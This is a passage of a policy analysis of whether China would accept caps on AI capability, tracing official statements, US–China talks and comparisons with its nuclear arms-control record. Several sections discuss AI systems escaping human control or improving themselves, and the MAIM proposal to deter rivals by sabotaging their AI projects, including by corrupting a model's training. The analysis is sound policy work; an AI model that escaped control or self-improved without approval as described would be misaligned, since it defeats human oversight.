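The Chinese government has not said publicly whether it would accept a cap on AI capability. Its officials talk mostly about who may develop AI and who should write the rules. They have agreed with the United States to set up a channel for warnings about AI accidents, and some Chinese scientists have signed calls for limits that would bind their own country. These statements carry different weight, because a ministry spokesman speaks for the government while a professor speaks only for himself, even if he advises ministers. State media follow the Communist Party's line but are often harsher than diplomats.

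### The official texts of 2023 and 2025

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The government says in it that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' work on AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This criticism was plainly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

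The government also wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It called for testing matched to the level of risk and urged major powers in particular to be prudent about military AI.

An equal right to develop AI is incompatible with a freeze, but compatible with a common ceiling if every country can buy the chips to reach it. Human control could also be a strict standard, since a government that took it literally would have to stop work on any system it could not control. But the Initiative contains no test of control and no penalty for losing it, so in practice it is a declaratory measure.

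Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading the technology, for example through better digital infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The point on safety covers risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan sets no limits on AI capability or computing power.

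According to Castillo and Chan, Xi has since called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Open release is hard to combine with strict limits because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The reply to the calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, a reporter asked about it at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

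Guo did not say whether AI development should slow down. Xinhua, the state news agency, presents his words as a response both to the American executives who had called for a slowdown and to Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit Amodei's argument much better than the call for a slowdown. So his answer shows that the government resented the description of China as a danger, but it is very weak evidence of what the government would do if offered an equal limit.

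The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had been blunter the day before. In an editorial that Castillo and Chan quote, it dismissed Amodei's essay as a veiled call to "contain" China. It said the essay might look like a plea for global security but was "packed with containment provisions" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper had a point, since Amodei did want to keep the chip controls during a slowdown. Its complaint would be much weaker against a proposal without those controls.

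The Commerce Ministry used similar language that month in a separate dispute over American accusations that Chinese developers were distilling American models. It said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whether this would affect the coming summit between Xi and Trump. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026). Her wording was almost the same as that of the 2023 Initiative.

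Several of these complaints closely resemble what China used to say about nuclear agreements.

| Complaint | About nuclear agreements | About AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong want a monopoly | Chinese government, 1964: the Moscow test ban preserved the monopoly of three powers | Commerce Ministry: the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" |
| The real aim is to hold China back | Peking Radio, 1963: an attempt "to bind China hand and foot" | Global Times: a veiled call to "contain" China |
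| A few countries are forming a club | Qiao Guanhua, 1971: a disarmament conference would become a permanent club | Mao Ning: countries should not form closed and exclusive circles |

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese officials also complain about containment and monopoly in trade disputes, where nobody is proposing limits. China also acted differently. In 1963 it answered the test ban with a plan for total nuclear disarmament that the other powers were certain to refuse. In 2026 it made no such counter-proposal, and within two weeks of Guo's remarks it agreed to regular talks on AI with the United States.

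### What China has agreed to

The clearest restriction on AI that China and the United States have both accepted concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use them. American officials had been urging China to make this commitment since that spring. It restricts what a government may let an AI system do, but not how capable the system may be. Nobody can check whether either side complies. China also gave up little by agreeing, because its leaders had always insisted on central control of nuclear weapons and were unlikely to hand that control to a computer.

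Chinese and American delegations first met for broader talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from China's state broadcaster, calls the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found "very limited consensus" and no agreement in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's own summary. In the state-run Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Chinese experts blamed American hegemony for undermining cooperation.

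The dialogue then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo confirmed the following week that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

On 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system of alerts about AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Those controls are the trade measure that most affects Chinese AI companies. As long as they stay off the agenda, these negotiators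 cannot offer China the access to compute that would make a common limit on AI worth having.

According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He suggested that they continue the AI dialogue, work together to prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes his warmer opening remarks, in which he spoke of a shared "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good.

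The two governments announced at the end of the visit that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as "light on details". The American version had little more detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. It was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

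According to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent thought later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China can discuss both without conceding anything about who is ahead. A terrorist with a biological weapon threatens the weaker country as much as the stronger one, and an agreement to stop such terrorists would leave China free to catch up.

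Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and the system to be "fair and equitable", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also called communication with Washington integral to "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Guo evidently used "strategic stability" as Chinese leaders do, to mean the state of the whole relationship. He was describing the AI talks as part of good relations between the two countries, not as a safeguard for when relations are bad.

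### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the promised round of talks in November. About a week before the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that they would use a new dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks for the regional summit there, said on 17 November that APEC members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that they were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use, which is very different from limiting capability.

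Xi and Trump met on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. He raised AI last, after trade, Taiwan, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In the same account, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

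Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the talks in Shenzhen and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi could therefore call for cooperation on safety with little risk that the United States would respond by proposing a demanding treaty, much as China could support a nuclear test ban in the 1980s.

The next day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Bessent was more specific. He told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right, they extended the 2024 promise from nuclear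 weapons to all military uses. But Xinhua's account includes neither joint rules nor a promise about the armed forces. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, though Chinese officials have used the same phrase since 2023 without meaning anything so definite.

On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese business magazine Caixin ran a caption that still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the two governments may have decided to count the presidents' own conversation as the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published a list of reportable incidents, an agreed test or any other result by early December.

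### What state media wanted from the talks

In CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, gave the fullest Chinese description of what the dialogue might produce. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told it that the two sides had very little time in September, so they mainly set out their positions and concerns and left specific problems for November. The "low-hanging fruit" in the title, meaning the easiest areas of cooperation, are the incident channel and measures to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The commentators stress that American and Chinese experts had already discussed both ideas unofficially for years.

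They also explain why the two countries misunderstand each other. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety organisations, told them that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so some official statements are hard to interpret. When the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI *anquan* risks, he may have meant models escaping human control, foreign hackers or both.

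The two countries also sort risks differently. A Chinese national standards committee sorts them into three classes: risks in the technology itself, risks from how people apply it, and wider effects that follow from its use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use seven classes, including discrimination, privacy and misuse. The CCTV commentators conclude that Americans worry about a catastrophe for humanity, while China worries about concrete harm from AI in everyday use. American participants in the unofficial talks have repeatedly asked whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people fear losing control of AI.

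That contrast is too simple, even on the commentators' own evidence. The first questions they list for the governments to discuss are what would count as a major risk and which model behaviours would amount to a serious loss of control. Their example of an incident that both countries would need to know about at once is a model that has escaped.

Their second and most demanding proposal is for the governments to agree on which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what information they must share, with consequences for failing to report. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a shorter version of the commentary, argues that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. China has never offered anything similar for its nuclear forces. An AI accident report need not reveal where any weapon is, but it could reveal how advanced a laboratory's secret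 models are, so companies in both countries might resist.

The third proposal is to bring more countries into the discussion. The commentators complain that the Western AI safety community is a small elite that constantly discusses China but has few Chinese participants. They argue that other countries would be slow to accept global standards if the United States led the writing of them without China. This is close to the government's own position. It concerns who writes the rules, and China could hold it whether the rules were strict or weak. State media did not propose a cap on capability.

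### Scientists who have called for limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have asked for much stricter rules than their government has. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of conferences, and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others bar systems from carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

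A red line of this kind limits capability, but a country that is behind can accept it more easily than a freeze. It applies equally to everyone and prohibits only certain dangerous abilities, so that country can still improve its models in other ways. However, a model that can do excellent AI research might also be able to improve itself, so the red line becomes closer to a general cap as models get better.

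Yao and Zhang also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and others. They argue that governments must be ready to halt the development of AI systems if their capabilities become worrying enough. Xue's involvement is notable because he advises the Chinese government on governing AI and has chaired its national expert committee on the subject. However, he took part as a scholar, and no ministry has repeated the demand.

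Chinese specialists in international relations tend to be more cautious. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a leading figure in the unofficial talks, told the state broadcaster that an incident channel and measures against misuse were both in China's interest. CISS has spent years on the groundwork through its dialogue with American experts. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked through specific scenarios to compare what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They were trying to agree on levels of risk, which governments would need before they could agree on any threshold.

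Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing argued in iFeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that China and the United States should first work out which questions are about safety risks, which concern the regulation of research and development, and which incidents they need to tell each other about promptly to avoid misjudgement. A limit on capability would belong to the second group, while everything China had agreed to by then belonged to the first or third.

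Abiri moves in that direction in a Caixin article, where he thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Requiring them to pass a safety test before release would be a conditional limit, since a company could go as far as it liked if it could show that the result was safe. A follower might prefer this to a fixed ceiling, but only if it had a say in designing the tests.

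Other Chinese scholars have been hopeful in more general terms. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) describes AI risks that neither country can manage alone. After Trump's visit in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw September's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

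These scholars are probably not typical. Foreigners hear most from Chinese experts who attend conferences with them, and those experts usually believe in cooperation. Forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal may have gone wrong for a similar reason. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News she doubted that the two governments would take aggressive action together, since both value AI as a way to compete.

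### AI as a source of growth

Much of the Chinese government treats AI mainly as something to spread through the economy. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. A country can reach targets like these with models that already exist or soon will, without first building a superintelligence.

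China might lose little from a cap that stopped everyone from training far more capable models if it wants AI chiefly for factories and hospitals, because it could still use the permitted models. But officials who see AI as infrastructure may also see little reason for a cap, and may suspect that foreign talk of catastrophe is meant to slow China's growth. Guo's complaint about fear-mongering fits that suspicion. The AI Plus plan therefore shows that China has an interest in AI well below any likely ceiling, but not that it would agree to one.

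### How Chinese writers use the nuclear comparison

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote in their statement that coordination between scientists and between governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and argued that humanity needed to coordinate again on AI. They were thinking of the superpowers' success in avoiding war, in which unofficial meetings of scientists played a part. They did not discuss the treaties that China refused to sign, or whether a limit might leave their own country behind.

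The Global Times drew the opposite lesson from the same period when it called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Its editorial described the Cold War as a time when one power organised others to contain its rival, and saw an AI agreement on American terms as another attempt at containment. Both readings have support in the nuclear record, since American–Soviet arms control reduced the danger of war and was also partly an attempt to keep China from getting the bomb.

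The incident channel has a Cold War precedent in the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Some American commentators call the channel a "red telephone", while Chinese officials have described it more plainly as a means of communication. A hotline is the part of Cold War arms control that a weaker state can copy most easily, because it works the same way however many missiles or chips each side has.

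## Does China's nuclear record tell us how it would treat limits on AI?

The nuclear record seems to support a simple forecast:

1. China refused limits on its nuclear forces while it was behind.
2. China is behind in AI.
3. Therefore China will refuse a cap on AI capability.

Both premises are roughly true. China has never accepted a limit on its warheads, although it signed the test ban while far behind, and its best AI models still trail the American ones by some months. But the conclusion depends on two further claims. The first is that China refused nuclear limits because it was behind, but scholars have several rival explanations for the refusal. The second, which has much less evidence behind it, is that Chinese leaders would see a cap on AI as the same sort of bargain as a cap on missiles.

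### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

McGuire makes the fullest version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He argues that China's long refusal of substantive arms control also shapes its approach to AI safety, and that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements the following year. For the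 US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

How China organises its diplomacy gives McGuire some support. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry has assigned AI to its Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Officials who gained their experience on nuclear issues may well approach AI the same way, though only the top leaders could decide on a cap.

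Others hold parts of the argument. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks China is racing for nuclear parity so that it does not have to negotiate while behind. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he considers this a better parallel to AI than Cold War arms control agreements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave only the conclusion, on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but disagrees and thinks Beijing may have its own reasons to slow down.

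McGuire thinks China will not agree to an effective limit on AI while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He therefore wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead from the eight months he estimated in May to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then be worried enough about American AI to welcome even modest limits on it. The nuclear record gives this remedy little support. China turned down nearly every nuclear agreement in the 1960s and 1970s, when it was furthest behind, and became more cooperative after the superpowers began to cut their own forces. McGuire could answer that China could then rely on a small, cheap retaliatory force instead of negotiating, and that AI offers nothing similar.

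Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also start from the premise that China is behind, but they think this is why it wants AI arms control, since it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Being behind is therefore not enough to predict whether China would support limits on AI. A country that is behind should oppose a limit that binds only itself and welcome one that mainly binds its rival. China's nuclear diplomacy fit this pattern in 1982, when it asked the superpowers to halve their forces before it reduced its own.

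### What carries over

China's suspicion of rules written by whoever is ahead applies to AI with little change. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, traces this suspicion largely to the history of test bans. Chinese officials thought the superpowers had done all the testing they needed and then restricted everyone else. Wu does not discuss AI, but the parallel is easy to infer because the American companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 lead the field.

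*MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao for the view that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. The article connects this distrust to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century, which left officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second place. This wariness makes a cap less acceptable to Beijing, particularly if Washington has already drafted it.

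The demand that the strongest move first has also reappeared. Around the start of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many people took as a signal of China's conditions for the coming talks. CCTV asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". It suggested that Washington investigate companies such as Anthropic and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

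Meeting this condition is much easier than halving a nuclear arsenal. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of it. The Trump administration runs an unpublished licensing system that covers advanced American models but exempts open Chinese ones, and Illinois will require independent audits of leading developers from January 2028. If the condition in the post is sincere, an American first step would make a cap more acceptable to Beijing. But the nuclear precedent is discouraging, because China's terms became vaguer after the superpowers had made the cuts it first specified.

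Inspection is more complicated. A nuclear inspector might reveal where China's missiles are, but a data centre inspector would learn little about location, because the largest centres are big and hot enough for satellites to find. The inspector might learn how the models work, but the country with the better models has more to lose from that. If China and the United States admitted each other's inspectors to their laboratories, the Chinese inspectors would probably learn more. This is an inference, but it suggests that the more stubborn objections to close inspection could come from American companies.

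China has a different reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who counted the chips in its data centres would also find any smuggled ones. Kimmel thinks Beijing still hesitates to offer the openness that arms control requires. But *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civilian nuclear sites under a treaty and works with Chinese regulators there. China's dislike of inspection therefore makes a cap somewhat less acceptable, but it probably matters less than it did for missiles.

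Gallagher finds that China has preferred promises to numerical limits throughout its nuclear diplomacy, which suggests that it would be reluctant to accept a numerical cap on compute. American negotiators may in turn be reluctant to accept a promise instead. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was short-lived. It depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

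### What may not carry over

#### Nobody knows how much AI is enough

China could accept a tiny arsenal because its leaders thought a few warheads were enough. There is no agreed level of AI capability that counts as enough. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one," in a part of their article that they acknowledge was largely written by an AI model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a capability lead of several months could become a massive strategic advantage.

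If no level of AI capability is enough for security, as a small arsenal was with nuclear weapons, then a freeze is more dangerous for the country behind than it was with missiles, and so less acceptable. But for the same reason, a limit on the leader is worth more to that country. China gained little when a treaty capped American missiles in the 1970s, because the United States still had more than enough to hit every Chinese target. A cap that stopped American labs from building a decisive AI system would protect China directly.

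The idea of having "enough" may also apply to AI to some extent. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain from a technology only as fast as they can work it into training and doctrine, which takes years. A lead of a few months in the laboratory may therefore make little difference on the battlefield. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that a country that is not first to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding accidents and disruption. If Chinese leaders think this way, they can tolerate second place for a time and would find a cap easier to accept.

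#### AI makes money

A limit on AI could slow a country's economic growth as well as affect its security, whereas a limit on nuclear warheads affects only security because warheads have no commercial use. China faced a smaller version of this problem in the test ban talks, when it tried to exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Negotiators could hardly exempt peaceful AI because, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment.

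This makes a cap less acceptable to Beijing, especially a low one. But a cap would also hurt the United States, and a high one would leave room for the factory and office uses that the Chinese government emphasises in its plans. Chinese companies also compete for foreign customers with models that are cheap and free to download, so they might lose less from a limit on the most advanced models than American companies that charge for having the best ones.

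#### The builder could be the victim

Unlike a warhead in storage, an advanced AI system could escape its developers' control and harm the country that built it along with everyone else. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's core interest, its hold on power. It also suspects that Beijing is confident in its control over Chinese labs and worries more that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from investors.

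Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestrained AI race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that would do China 100 units of harm, and that a cap on both countries would lower the chance to 4 per cent. The cap would then spare China 6 units of harm on average, and China should accept it if staying in second place would do less harm than that. A nuclear freeze offered China no such benefit, because it would have left the danger of an American attack unchanged. China's choice on AI therefore depends heavily on its estimate of the danger. It also depends on whose labs would slow down, since China gains little by restraining itself if the main risk comes from American labs.

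Some Chinese statements suggest that the leadership takes the risk seriously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning in Davos that "reckless competition" among countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that the two countries share a responsibility not to contribute jointly to systemic or even existential risk.

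If Jeffrey Lewis is right that Chinese leaders feared losing control of forces on alert more than they feared a surprise attack, they have given up military readiness for control before. That would make a cap on AI more acceptable to them. But McGuire thinks they worry mainly about falling further behind. Kimmel also warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may partly mean protection from foreign technology.

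#### The gap is smaller

A Beijing insider told the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that even if China doubled its arsenal to 600 weapons and deployed them all, it would still have thousands fewer than the United States or Russia. China has since reached 600 and still has thousands fewer than either country. In AI, however, no one estimates that the best Chinese models are much more than nine months behind the frontier.

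China would therefore give up far less by accepting a common ceiling on AI near today's frontier than it would have by accepting a nuclear freeze. The Soviet Union accepted its first missile limits once it had caught up in launchers, and China could catch up in AI within a year or two. But the small gap also encourages China to wait. If Kimmel is right that China refuses to negotiate while it is behind, it may prefer to catch up first.

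The gap in compute makes limits less acceptable to China. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. This is much lower than Parrack's one-to-nine ratio for the two countries' overall compute because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. On balance, the smaller lag makes a cap on capability more acceptable than a nuclear cap was, but it does not make a cap on compute more acceptable.

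#### China now writes rules too

In 1963 the People's Republic had no seat at the United Nations. It now has a permanent seat on the Security Council and has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. Perry World House treats it as a global leader in AI alongside the United States. Governments have less reason to suspect a trap in a limit they helped to write, so China's higher standing makes a cap more acceptable to it if it is a co-author. That standing may also make an American draft even less welcome, because China can now promote an alternative. Dodge and Hochberg see the new organisation as such an alternative, a way to slow the leader in AI while Beijing sets the terms.

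Wu thinks "nuclear learning" can also change beliefs about arms control. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial talks with Americans have trained young Chinese scholars and shown missile officers how foreigners discuss nuclear weapons. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will see a shared interest in reducing nuclear risk until they are confident that China's forces can survive a first strike. The equivalent for AI might be confidence that China could withstand whatever a more advanced American system might do.

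### Could the threat of sabotage supply an "enough"?

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an answer that does not require the weaker country to match the stronger one. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of "mutual assured destruction." Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

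They argue that rivals would fear a state that alone controlled a superintelligence, because it might develop weapons that defeated all their defences, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure them. They also argue that advanced AI development is easy to disrupt because it depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, laboratories with lax security, and fragile supply chains for chips. A rival could begin by hacking or by corrupting a model's training, and move on to physical attacks if those failed. They think the clearest trigger for such sabotage would be a fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

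The proposal would clearly appeal to China, which would need only enough skill at sabotage to stop an American project in time, rather than as much compute as the United States. This resembles minimum deterrence. The proposal might also help produce a formal limit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states that can sabotage each other to prefer inspection and agreed red lines, and they think the threat of sabotage could enforce the agreement.

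But MAIM works differently from nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja call it a form of preemption, because a state would attack a rival's AI project before being attacked itself. China has built its nuclear strategy on striking only after an enemy has struck. We can only infer whether that habit would restrain China here, and it may not do so in cyberspace. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Espionage is, however, much less aggressive than destroying an American data centre.

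Hendrycks and Khoja also answer a criticism by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that sabotage may not do enough harm to deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. In an invented example, stopping is worth 0, success is worth 100, and sabotage destroys equipment worth 5. Even if the rival has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, which is better than stopping. By contrast, if nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 on an attacker, even a 10 per cent chance of it makes an attack worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10.

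In this example, sabotage would deter the racing country only if it caused a loss of more than about 11. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that rivals could escalate if it carried on. They add that the threat would be useful even if it only slowed a race down. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it does not give China the settled confidence that a few surviving missiles gave it.

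Each country would also have to see what the other was doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A government might mistakenly attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a real breakthrough. Spying on a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from stealing its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but consider it a danger of any race to superintelligence.

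The lack of a clear "enough" is a problem here too, because a state has to decide how much progress is too much. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks self-improving AI could go from the red line to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. Their example is the American power grid, which they say the threat of retaliation protects from cyberattack. That example depends on both sides having a similar idea of what would be intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects more generally that the scheme works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. A rival that did not know the rules could mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

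Some researchers would instead seek sufficient security through resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States better able to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that being first matters less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. They write as Americans, but resilience fits China's nuclear tradition better than sabotage does. China secured its deterrent by protecting missiles in tunnels. The counterpart in AI would be protecting power grids, banks and military networks so that a superior system could not quickly disable them. Nobody knows how much protection that would take, or whether it is possible against a true superintelligence.

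### Agreements that fit the record

If China approaches AI as it has approached nuclear weapons, it should find some AI agreements much easier to accept than others. The comparisons below are inferences from its nuclear record.

| Possible agreement | Nearest nuclear case | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks | No first use, and the promises not to target Russia or the United States | Some freedom to automate its forces |
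| Warnings of AI incidents | Advance notice of some missile tests | Some secrecy about accidents |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Free release of its most capable models |
| A ceiling that the leader reaches first | The offer of 1982 | Nothing until it catches up, then the right to go further |

#### The experts' proposal of September 2026

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published a set of pledges on the use of military AI in the second week of September. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents their work as an American and a Chinese perspective. Sisson and Jiang both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue to mutual interest, not mutual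 trust.

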